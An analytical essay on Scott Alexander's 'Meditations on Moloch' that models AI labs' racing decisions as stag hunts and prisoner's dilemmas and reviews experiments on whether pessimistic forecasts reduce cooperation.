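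People can often take smaller steps towards solving a coordination problem. Alexander wrote that no individual scientist has an incentive to adopt stricter statistical methods alone. A LessWrong reader suggested that a scientist could start by praising colleagues whose standards are a little above average and criticising those whose standards are below it. The scientist gives up very little by doing this. If others copy it, careless work stops being an advantage and the average rises, without everyone having to switch at once.

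Another commenter complained that the essay leaves readers unaware that economists already work on these problems. Economists have studied common resources, free riders and external costs for generations, and the commenter had met many people who mistook the essay for an education in the subject. Those readers missed ideas that apply to the essay's lake, where each unfiltered farm costs the other farms a total of $999 a month. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging polluters for the harm they do to others, and a monthly tax of $999 would make the $300 filter much cheaper than polluting. Alternatively, one company could own all thousand farms. It would lose $1,000 for every filter it switched off to save $300, so it would keep them all running without any law.

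The complaint is largely fair. Alexander tells readers that government can solve the fish farmers' problem and says almost nothing about how. Leaving out remedies that already exist makes such problems look worse than they are. But Pigou's remedy, a tax, works only where a government exists to impose it, and the essay's darkest passages are about competitors with no government above them.

### The case for reading it as diagnosis

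Eliezer Yudkowsky showed in *Moloch's Toolbox* how useful this kind of argument can be when the writer sticks to causes. In the chapter, a cynical economist, a visitor from a better-organised world and a man who thinks people are simply stupid discuss why American hospitals kept giving some babies an intravenous feed that damaged their livers when Europe had already approved a safer one. The economist sorts such failures by cause: the person who makes the decision isn't the one who benefits from it, the people deciding can't tell good information from bad, or the system is stuck in several places at once, so nobody can improve it alone.

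Her example of a stuck system is venture capital. Suppose there is a rule that successful founders must have red hair, and most investors think it is silly. A new company needs several rounds of funding from different investors and fails if it misses one. An investor in the first round will therefore avoid a blonde founder, expecting the second-round investors to refuse her, and they will refuse her because of what they expect from the third. The rule survives although hardly anyone believes it. Something similar happens in elections where the candidate with the most votes wins. Someone who likes Carol best, then Bob, then Alice will vote for Bob if Carol is running third, because a vote for Carol would be wasted, and so Carol always looks weaker than she is.

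An explanation like this suggests a repair. A ballot that let voters rank the candidates would allow Carol's supporters to vote for her safely, and an investor willing to fund a company through every round could ignore hair colour. Cecie admits that repairs are difficult, partly because voters have heard so many clever arguments from people who want to change the system for their own purposes that they can't recognise an honest one. She also says that individuals can't wish their way out of a trap. But when the visitor asks whether one should eventually admit that nobody can stop the deaths and that the reasons don't matter, she says no, because the details matter. The American regulator approved the safer feed in 2018, the year after Yudkowsky published the book.

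Cecie's account also gives the best defence of the name Moloch. Voters would know whom to blame if a king stood in the polling booth and gave them an electric shock for choosing Carol. They find it much harder to see a trap with no king. Yudkowsky says Alexander named the enemy in the hope that this would help.

### Where the text resists

A defender can apply this reading to most of the essay. All fourteen examples describe incentives, several include a fix, and the long-run forecast is conditional. A defender can also say that the Gardener is a remedy for a distant future in which technology has removed every other restraint, and has no bearing on how to regulate a coffee plantation now.

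The word "only" is harder to explain away. Someone who claims that a problem has only one solution has to show that the others fail, and Alexander shows this just for a single country that walls itself off from the world. He never discusses the many arrangements between that and a ruler of the universe, most obviously treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several that limited their nuclear weapons, with no power above them to enforce the terms. Such treaties may be too fragile for the technologies he had in mind, but the essay doesn't argue this.

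Alexander's treatment of Elua has a similar gap. If love and art have survived thousands of years of competition, the most useful thing a diagnostician could do is find out what protected them and whether people can strengthen it. Alexander names some of the protections but never asks which ones people could reinforce, and by the end he describes their success as luck. Mowshowitz calls hope the essay's most vital part and complains that so little of the essay is about Elua. His own post ends by asking how Elua manages all those unfortunate accidents.

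The defence is weakest on artificial intelligence, the subject for which people now cite the essay most. Alexander leaves the result open, since strong AI might or might not share human values, but his one large unconditional claim is that somebody will build it. A reader who accepts this, and who also accepts that several competing systems would mean doom, has little reason to campaign for a treaty and some reason to hope that the right laboratory gets far ahead. Alexander doesn't recommend a race, and he wrote before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But he mentions a ban on strong AI only as something one country might try while all the others carry on, and doesn't consider a ban joined by every country able to build it.

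## When a forecast of defection can make itself true

A reader who finishes the Moloch essay may well conclude that someone will build dangerous AI and that no treaty will stop it. The fatalism objection holds only if that conclusion makes the race more likely. A bank run is the classic example of a belief making itself true in this way.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. Merton illustrates this with a fictional bank, the Last National Bank. One Wednesday in 1932, a false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank really is insolvent. Merton's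 other examples include a student who worries so much about failing an exam that he fails it, and two countries that both think war is inevitable and keep building up their armies until it comes. More broadly, a self-fulfilling forecast is one that comes true because people believed it and acted on it. Forecasts in astronomy cannot do this, since predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

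Merton mentioned the opposite case in a footnote and called it a suicidal prophecy, a forecast that fails because people believe it and act in ways that prevent the outcome. If a radio station warns of a traffic jam on the motorway, enough drivers may take another road that the jam never forms. The drivers and the depositors both believe a gloomy forecast about what other people will do, but it gives the depositors a reason to do the same as everyone else and the drivers a reason to do the opposite.

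### Two labs and a belief threshold

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the social contract*, pictures two men side by side in a rowboat, each with one oar. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles, so each wants to row if the other rows and to rest if the other rests. This is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a passing hare.

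Two AI labs could be in the same position. Each must choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of its systems' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The table gives invented payoffs for one lab, and the other's are the same.

| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability that the other lab paces, pacing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Pacing is better when 10*p* is more than 4 + 4*p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. This figure is the lab's belief threshold, which is how likely the other lab must be to cooperate for cooperating to be the lab's own best choice.

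Suppose each lab thinks there is a 0.75 chance that the other will pace. Pacing is then worth 7.5 and racing 7, so both pace. A respected commentator now announces that the labs are bound to race, and each lab lowers its estimate to 0.60. Pacing is now worth 6 and racing 6.4, so both race and get 4 each instead of 10, although neither the technology nor the law has changed. The announcement would not have changed the labs' choices if their estimates had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, or from 0.50 to 0.35, because neither fall crosses the threshold.

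The threshold can be worked out for any stag hunt from the four payoffs T, R, P and S:

threshold = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is what a lab loses by pacing when its rival races, and R − T is what it gains by pacing when its rival paces. In the example, these are 4 and 2. In *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), a hare is worth 3, a share of a deer is worth 4 and hunting deer alone is worth nothing, so the threshold is 3/4. Skyrms points out that a pessimist would hunt hare in this game, and so would a cautious hunter who thought the others equally likely to hunt hare or deer.

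Cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder as more people join. Skyrms quotes the philosopher David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot. Suppose there are ten labs, each decides independently, and pacing is worthwhile only if all ten do it. If a lab thinks each of the other nine is 97 per cent likely to pace, it puts the chance that all of them will at 0.97⁹, or about 76 per cent, and it paces. At 95 per cent each, the chance is about 63 per cent and it races. A pessimistic essay could therefore make the lab race by lowering its confidence in each rival by only two percentage points.

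Deposit insurance ends bank runs by changing a payoff. For a depositor, S is what he gets if he leaves his money in the bank while everybody else withdraws. Insurance raises S to nearly the full deposit, so he no longer needs to care what the others believe. Merton reported that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the federal government began insuring deposits and tightened its banking laws, the average was 28 a year. Part of this fall probably had other causes. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reports an estimate that insurance in some states in the 1920s halved the number of suspensions due to runs, but runs accounted for only a small proportion of suspensions.

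Merton doubted that persuasion alone could break such circles. He thought most racial prejudice in America worked the same way, and that educational campaigns would not end it but changes to institutions might. This is awkward for critics who want Moloch-style writers to change their tone. In the example, if a government compensated any lab that paced while its rival raced, raising S from 0 to 3, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and the labs would go on pacing even after the commentator's announcement.

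### When beliefs make no difference

Now suppose that a lab that races alone can capture most of the market, which raises its payoff from 8 to 12. Racing then yields 12 rather than 10 if the rival paces, and 4 rather than 0 if the rival races, so even a lab that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. The game is now a one-shot prisoner's dilemma (the labs play it only once), and there is no belief threshold. As with the fish farmers, a forecast of defection cannot change either lab's choice.

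In the game of chicken, pessimism can even encourage restraint. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose racing is so destructive that each lab gets only 1 if both race, while a lab that paces alone gets 2. The other payoffs are still 10 for pacing together and 12 for racing alone. Pacing is now worth 2 + 8*p* and racing 1 + 11*p*, so a lab should pace only when *p* is below 1/3. A lab that becomes convinced its rival will race therefore paces.

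In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjostrom (2012) studied how an outsider with extreme views can use a public message to influence two players who must each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. When expecting a hawk makes each player more hawkish, as in a stag hunt, a hawkish outsider can push both towards conflict. When expecting a hawk makes each player more dovish, as in chicken, a hawkish outsider cannot manipulate them. A dovish outsider can, but the message makes one player more dovish and the other more hawkish. This suggests that the public talk to worry about comes from pessimists in a stag hunt and from optimists in chicken.

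Real labs make decisions repeatedly, and this can make beliefs matter again in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the labs play the game with the payoff of 12 every year, and each values a payoff next year at half as much as the same payoff this year (a discount factor of 0.5). The rival either races every year, or paces until the other lab races and then races for ever. The table shows the total value of each policy to a lab that does not know which type of rival it faces.

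| | Rival paces until the other races | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, but switch to racing if the rival races | 20 | 4 |
| Race from the start | 16 | 8 |

Two labs that keep pacing each earn 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. A lab that races against a rival willing to pace gets 12 in the first year and 4 a year afterwards, for a total of 16 when later years are discounted at the same rate. Pacing is better if the chance that the rival is willing to pace is above 1/2. The two labs are again in a stag hunt, and a forecast that lowers this chance from 0.6 to 0.4 makes them race.

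Skyrms traced this argument to Hobbes and Hume, who both thought that people keep agreements because they will need partners in future. He concluded that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which still leaves a problem of trust. The post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* adds that most real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, but that repeated games usually allow several cooperative outcomes, and the players may disagree about which is best. Two labs that both want to slow down could still disagree about how much each should.

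In the repeated game, how much a forecast can influence the labs depends on how much they care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is only about 7 per cent, so a lab would keep pacing unless it became convinced that its rival was almost certain to race. With a discount factor of 0.25 or less, no degree of trust makes pacing the better choice. The same is true if one lab can win the race outright in the first year, because there are no later years in which to punish it. People who disagree about how much gloomy forecasts matter may therefore disagree about which game the AI race resembles.

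### A warning carries two messages

Writers who forecast a race usually add that it would be a disaster. The forecast lowers a lab's estimate of *p*, which favors racing, but the warning favors restraint because it lowers the payoff the lab expects if both race, and with it the threshold. If that payoff falls from 4 to 1 in the original stag hunt, racing is worth 1 + 7*p* and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

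| What the lab has heard | Chance that the rival paces | Threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 2/3 | 7.5 | 7.0 | Pace |
| "Others will race" | 0.60 | 2/3 | 6.0 | 6.4 | Race |
| "Racing ruins everyone" | 0.75 | 1/3 | 7.5 | 6.25 | Pace |
| Both messages | 0.60 | 1/3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | Pace |
| Both messages, with more pessimism | 0.30 | 1/3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | Race |

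A frightening essay can thus make readers both more pessimistic about their rivals and more willing to pace. It does harm only if their estimate of the chance that rivals will pace falls below the new threshold. Experiments are needed to measure how much either message influences people.

Writers on the AI race sometimes add that whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy. This lowers S, the payoff for pacing alone. If S falls from 0 to −4 and the other payoffs in the original stag hunt stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.8. A lab that thinks its rival is 75 per cent likely to pace will then race, even though it has not lowered that estimate. Critics who look only for predictions of defection would miss this effect.

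In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the warning that "racing ruins everyone" does not help if it means only that both labs suffer when both race, because each still does better by racing whatever the other does. It helps only if the labs also come to believe that racing alone is dangerous, so that T falls below 10. The warning helps much more in the repeated version, where the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/8 if the payoff when both race is 1 a year.

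Each lab also has to consider what its rival has heard. Each has more reason to expect its rival to pace if it knows the rival believes racing is ruinous, and more reason to expect it to race if it knows the rival has heard a forecast of a race. A public message can therefore affect the labs more than the same message delivered to each in secret.

### The country that shocks itself

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a dystopia without a dictator, shows what can happen without common knowledge. Citizens must kill anyone who refuses the shocks, objects to them, or fails to enforce this rule, so a citizen who spares his neighbour risks his own life.

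This story has no police force, and nobody benefits from the shocks. Expectations alone keep them going. If every citizen expected no punishment, they would all switch off their machines, and nobody would be punished. But if a citizen thinks death is a hundred times worse than carrying on with the shocks, he should refuse only when the chance of punishment is below 1 per cent, which makes this a stag hunt with a threshold of 99 per cent.

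The shocks are not a self-fulfilling prophecy by Biggs's definition, which requires at least some of the people involved to misunderstand what is happening. Merton's depositors think they are reacting to a weak bank and don't realise that their own withdrawals are destroying it. The citizens understand their situation, as do drivers in Britain, who know that they keep left only because everyone else does. The citizens would therefore learn nothing new from an essay explaining the trap. Such an essay might help the head of an AI lab who thinks his rivals are reckless by nature and hasn't considered that they may be racing because he is racing.

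The blogger at Nintil expected the rule to start collapsing at a family dinner. A dinner does create common knowledge, since everyone at the table hears the criticism and sees the others hear it. But knowing that everyone hates the shocks doesn't protect the person who speaks unless the relatives also know that nobody at the table will carry out the punishment. The blogger relies on family affection for this, which is not part of Alexander's two rules, and he admits that the shocks would continue in a model with only those rules.

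Affection has to be very reliable to make speaking safe. Suppose the speaker is at the table with five relatives, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of turning him in. The chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent, so he should keep quiet if he will accept only a 1 per cent risk. If each relative's chance is 0.1 per cent, the total risk is about half a per cent and he can speak. Plenty of families are probably that loyal, so the objection does show that the country would be less stable than Alexander suggested.

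Getting from one family to the whole country is harder. Suppose Ann tells Ben that she hates the shocks, and Ben later tells Cara. Cara now knows about Ben, and perhaps about Ann, but Ann doesn't know that Cara knows anything. In the street, Ann still has to behave as if everyone believed in the rule. Private conversations can build a group of people who trust one another, but at some point the group needs a public event where everyone can see how many others have come. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the police did not stop them. Everyone there could see that the crowd was too large to arrest. The Nintil blogger grants that his remedy might fail in an extreme religious sect or in a state like North Korea, where the authorities control what people know.

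If every AI lab head says in public that he would rather everybody slowed down, that preference becomes common knowledge. This is some reassurance in a stag hunt, because a lab that expects its rivals to slow down has no reason to race. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it is no reassurance, because each lab would race even if it expected the others to slow down, just as every fish farmer on Alexander's lake would rather everybody filtered but would still switch off his own filter.

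### Small doubts and public news

A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs don't seem to determine which one happens. If mood alone decided the outcome, almost any essay might tip it. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) attributes this apparent indeterminacy to the simplifying assumptions that players know the payoffs exactly and are certain what the others will do. A global game drops these assumptions by giving each player a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs.

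Their simplest example comes from the game theorists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Two people decide whether to invest in a project. Staying out pays nothing. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 if not, where θ measures how good the project is. When θ is between 0 and 1 and both people know its exact value, both investing and both staying out are stable outcomes.

If each person has only a private estimate of θ, one of these outcomes disappears. Someone whose estimate is below 0 will certainly stay out. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 knows the other person's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so the other is at least 50 per cent likely to stay out, and investing isn't worth the risk. The same reasoning then rules out investing at slightly higher estimates, and so on upwards. A matching argument works downwards from people whose estimates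 are above 1, who will certainly invest. The two arguments meet at 1/2, so each person invests if their estimate is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below.

In games like this, the players end up making the choice that would be best against a rival equally likely to pace or race. With the original payoffs, a lab that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to pace expects 5 from pacing and 6 from racing, so both labs race. If each lab gets only 1 when both race, the expected payoff from racing falls to 4.5 and both pace. This counts against the fatalism objection, because it suggests that the payoffs decide the outcome and the commentator only describes it. It also suggests that convincing the labs that a race would be ruinous matters more than sounding hopeful about their rivals.

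Morris and Shin also consider a version in which everybody sees the same public estimate of θ as well as their own private one. Suppose the public estimate is fairly precise and equal to 0.5. People then invest if their overall estimate, which combines the public and private information, is above 0.5. If the public estimate falls to 0.3, their formula implies that people invest only when their overall estimate is above about 0.92. Someone whose overall estimate is 0.6 would invest in the first case but not in the second. He thinks equally well of the project in both cases, but in the second he knows that everybody else has seen the bad news too. If the public estimate is precise enough compared with the private ones, both outcomes can become stable again.

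A famous essay or a television interview is public in this sense, so forecasting a race there could have more effect than making the same forecast in a private letter to each lab. But the players in the model know exactly how reliable the public estimate is. The labs know far more about their own plans than a blogger does, so they have little reason to treat his forecast as strong evidence.

### Why being right is not enough

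If the two labs do race after the commentator's announcement, he will probably point out that he was right. Merton wrote that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof", and he called the result a "reign of error". The Last National Bank did fail, as rumoured, but it would have survived for many years without the rumour. Whether a forecast fulfilled itself depends on what would have happened if people had believed something else.

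In the original stag hunt, either forecast comes true if both labs are sure of it. A lab that is certain its rival will race gets 4 from racing and 0 from pacing, so it races. If it is certain its rival will pace, it gets 10 from pacing and 8 from racing, so it paces. A forecaster who predicted a race could have a perfect record if the labs believed the forecast, and so could one who predicted restraint. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the forecast of a race, but the payoffs are a reason to prefer the forecast of restraint.

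When the belief changes, the behavior it predicted can stop. White trade unionists in Merton's day kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Many Black workers who could not get union jobs took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. In the industries where unions began to admit Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

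Critics of Moloch-style writing need the same kind of evidence, because a forecast can be believed and come true without having had any effect. Biggs found little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Studies of bank failures in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, on which Merton based his story, found that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Large depositors, who knew more about a bank's finances, tended to keep their money in sound banks. Likewise, a race that follows a forecast of one may have been going to happen anyway, as it would in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

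If the forecast caused the race, the commentator cannot use the race to defend fatalism. In that case, the labs raced because of what they believed about each other, so it is not true that they would have raced whatever anyone did.

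## Experiments on telling people that others will not cooperate

Experimenters can test the second and third premises of the fatalism objection, that readers come to expect their rivals to race and that this expectation changes what they do. No experiment has randomly assigned heads of AI companies to read Alexander's essay. The evidence comes from students playing for small sums, visitors to a national park, and managers and voters answering surveys. Most of it concerns the third premise, because experimenters can fairly easily change what people expect of one another and measure how they respond.

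### The Wall Street Game

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had Stanford undergraduates play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half were told it was the Wall Street Game and half the Community Game, and everything else was the same. In the first round, about a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game. The researchers ran a similar experiment in Hebrew with Israeli fighter pilots. They also asked people who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, to predict who would cooperate. The players these people expected to cooperate did so no more often than those they expected to defect, and they greatly underestimated how much the name would matter.

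The word "community" in a game's name might make people want to be generous, or it might make them expect generosity from their partner and so be willing to return it. Only the second explanation helps the fatalism objection, which is about what people expect of others. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the two in *Social framing effects*. Their players also cooperated more in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game. But the difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own move, even though a name that made people want to be generous should still have affected her. It also vanished when the players moved one after the other. In *Do People Care about Social Context*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) found that the name had no effect in a game where one person divides some money and the other has no say. The players seem to have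 used the name to guess what a partner was about to do.

Defecting always earns a player more money in a prisoner's dilemma, but some people dislike cheating a partner who has trusted them. A player like that may prefer to cooperate if her partner does and to defect if he doesn't, which makes the game a stag hunt for her. She will then cooperate only if she thinks her partner is likely enough to cooperate, and the name given to the game can change whether she thinks so.

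A game's name does not always affect cooperation in the same direction. In the repeated game in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), some players moved before others, and average contributions were significantly higher under the Wall Street name. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed results for names, but people's beliefs about others and their concern for others' payoffs both predicted how much they gave. Such correlations are weaker evidence than the experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues, because someone who has already decided to defect may prefer to believe that everyone else will. It would also be rash to assume, without testing, that a word such as "race" discourages cooperation.

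### People who give when others give

In an experiment published in 2001, Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr measured how much people's generosity depends on how much others give. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a student who kept it, but 0.4 to every member of the group if the student put it into a common project. A student who gave a token therefore lost 0.6, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. The students filled in a schedule of how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Any student's schedule might be used to decide the payments, so they had a reason to fill it in honestly.

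Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, which economists call conditional cooperation. About a third gave nothing whatever the others did. Later experiments have replicated these findings, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*. A forecast that others will not cooperate would not change what the free riders do, who behave like the farmers on Alexander's lake. It could lead the conditional cooperators to give less, even though the game's monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

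The same result explains why cooperation in these games usually decays over repeated rounds. Suppose one member of a group of four gives nothing, while the other three start by giving 10 tokens each and then match the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. They give 6.7 tokens each in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 1.3 in the sixth. If being told to expect little had made them start at 4, they would be giving about half a token by the sixth round, which is not very different. But if all four members are matchers, they keep giving whatever they gave at the start, so a remark that makes them start at 4 instead of 10 lowers every later contribution too. In this model, a group with a committed free rider and no way to punish him fails with or without pessimistic talk, so such talk does the most lasting harm to groups that could have kept cooperating without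 it.

### Signs in the Petrified Forest

Moloch-style writers who complain about what everyone is doing also inform people that everyone is doing it. The psychologist Robert Cialdini thought that many public campaigns make this mistake. Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, for example, had signs telling visitors that theft was removing 14 tons of fossilised wood a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) tested this on 2,655 visitors over five weeks in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*. They laid out marked pieces of wood along three paths, placed one of four signs at the start of each path, and counted the missing pieces every two hours. Rain halted one session, so one sign was tested with fewer pieces.

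| Message on the sign | Pieces laid out | Pieces taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 240 | 19 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 15 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood from the park | 300 | 5 | 1.67% |

The sign saying that many people steal did worst, and visitors took significantly more wood there than on the paths with the other three signs taken together. The comparison that matters most for the fatalism objection is less convincing. Visitors took 7.92 per cent of the pieces after reading that many others steal and 5.00 per cent after reading that nearly everyone doesn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166). The clearest finding is that the plain request not to take any wood worked well. These results rest on 55 stolen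 pieces, and the statistical tests treat each piece as a separate event, although one family could have taken several.

People often quote a stronger version of the result. A popular book quoted in *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* claims that visitors took only 2.92 per cent of the pieces when there was no sign, so the sign about other thieves "almost tripled theft". The 2006 paper compares four signs and reports no results for paths without a sign, so it does not support this figure.

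A souvenir is worth the same to a visitor whether or not others steal, so taking a piece of wood is not a move in a stag hunt. If the sign did increase theft, it probably did so by making theft seem normal, so talk of defection might do harm even where there is no belief threshold. Cialdini and colleagues advise campaigners to stress how strongly people disapprove of the behaviour rather than how common it is. In an AI race, the equivalent would be to publicise how many people inside the companies want to slow down.

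### Correcting people who are too pessimistic

In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk reported a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which found that people underestimate others' willingness to help fight global warming. About 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to the cause, but the average guess was that 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would.

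In a separate experiment, the same economists asked roughly 8,000 American adults to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that reduces carbon emissions. Some of them first learned how many Americans say they try to fight global warming, which most people had underestimated. Those people gave more than the others and supported climate policies more strongly, and the effect was strongest among people who doubted that global warming was a serious threat. The increase in giving was small compared with the $450.

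This experiment is some of the best evidence for the objection's third premise, because the researchers changed only what people believed about others, and those people's behaviour changed too. But the experiment raised people's expectations, and lowering them may not have an equal effect. The researchers also corrected people's beliefs with true information. Telling AI companies that their rivals are more willing to slow down than they seem would help only if this is true, and a company's public support for restraint is weaker evidence of that willingness than a donation is.

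### Four months of economics

A university microeconomics course exposes people to much more of this sort of argument than an essay does, since students may spend months learning why self-interested people defect. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students at Cornell University play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Economics majors defected 60 per cent of the time and other students 39 per cent. They also asked students at the beginning and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope of money or report a bill that was too low, and whether they thought others would. Over the term, answers became more cynical in a class taught by a game theory specialist than in an astronomy class.

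The gap in the game may have arisen because less cooperative people choose to study economics. Frey and Meier (2003) studied whether University of Zurich students gave to two charitable funds when they registered each semester. Business students gave less than others, but they already did so before taking any courses. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) doubted that economics students were less honest at all. They left addressed envelopes containing cash in university classrooms, and students in economics classes returned more of them than students in other classes.

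*Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (Girardi et al., 2021) followed students through four microeconomics courses with different content and compared them with similar students who took other subjects. It found no discernible effect on how selfish the students were or how selfish they thought other people were. This is a problem for the objection's second premise. If a whole course on incentives doesn't make students think worse of other people, a single blog essay probably won't either. But a typical economics course also covers remedies such as taxes, contracts and regulation, so it doesn't teach fatalism.

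### Bad news about the climate

Climate researchers have worried for longer than AI researchers that frightening messages make people give up. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, had students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. The frightening ending made students who strongly believed that the world is fair more sceptical about global warming. This is a form of discouragement, but those students rejected the forecast, whereas a fatalist accepts it. Surveys find that people who think climate change is unstoppable do less about it, but they can't show whether the belief or the inaction came first. Someone who doesn't want to give up flying has a motive for thinking that giving it up would make no difference.

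Hopeful messages can backfire too. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope*, found that people who read that the world was making progress in cutting emissions were less worried about climate change, and less motivated to act, than people who read that it was failing. Optimistic forecasts can start to defeat themselves this way, because people who think a problem is being solved have less reason to help.

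The largest experiment of this kind suggests that the effect depends on what researchers measure. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message, the sort that critics think makes people give up, increased willingness to share information about climate change on social media by 12.1 per cent, the largest effect on sharing of the eleven. None of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. The results don't support a general rule that alarm paralyses people, but posting a warning is much easier than the sustained work that a treaty campaign would need.

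### Messages about an AI race

Critics of Moloch-style arguments now worry about the message, roughly, that a country cannot slow down because its rival won't. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, giving this reason for rejecting a pause in September 2026. Few experiments have tested such messages, and the ones that seem to show the biggest effects are about weapons.

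In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) describes an experiment on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Americans mostly opposed the weapons when given no further information, but support rose when he presented them as more necessary, for instance to protect American troops. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms disappeared once they heard that America's adversaries were already developing such weapons. The experiment used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and Horowitz concedes that no group read that the weapons were worse than existing ones.

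*AI on the Battlefield* reports a similar result from 2,500 Americans. Telling them that rivals were already developing lethal AI weapons raised their support for such weapons, and so did telling them that allies were. Fear of being overtaken explains the first effect better than the second. Perhaps people reasoned that if friendly countries want these weapons, the weapons must be useful or acceptable, which is closer to how visitors may have read the sign about stolen wood. These experiments most resemble the process the objection describes, and they suggest that an accurate report that rivals are building something may do as much harm as an exaggerated forecast.

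*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a survey experiment on competition between the United States and China. American respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article that urged the United States to stay ahead, quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war, or quoted Stephen Hawking on the same danger and on using AI for the good of all. The Musk article lowered agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. The other two changed little, although the Hawking article gave much the same warning as the Musk one. Since every respondent first read that a race was beginning, the experiment cannot show what effect that announcement had. Respondents did not treat racing and cooperating as opposites, as the correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation was only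 −0.05.

Some small experiments have tested fatalism about treaties more directly. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group linked to LessWrong estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being an American president who learns that China's AI is rapidly improving itself and whose advisers recommend a military strike. Their estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the others', and they put the chance of a mutual pause at 19 per cent instead of 13. A single frightening message may therefore make cooperation seem more likely. But the sample was tiny, and another small experiment with a similar crisis found no significant change in people's attitudes to cooperation.

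In *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes*, stories about broken promises in the US-China trade war made respondents trust the other country less. This supports the objection's second premise, although a writer can call a race inescapable without accusing anyone of breaking promises.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested how a message they called fatalistic affects business decisions. About 500 American adults with management experience read two cases, one about using AI to hire staff and one about using it to approve loans, and said whether the company should adopt it. Between the cases, a third of them read an opinion piece arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI. Another third read that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, and the rest read nothing.

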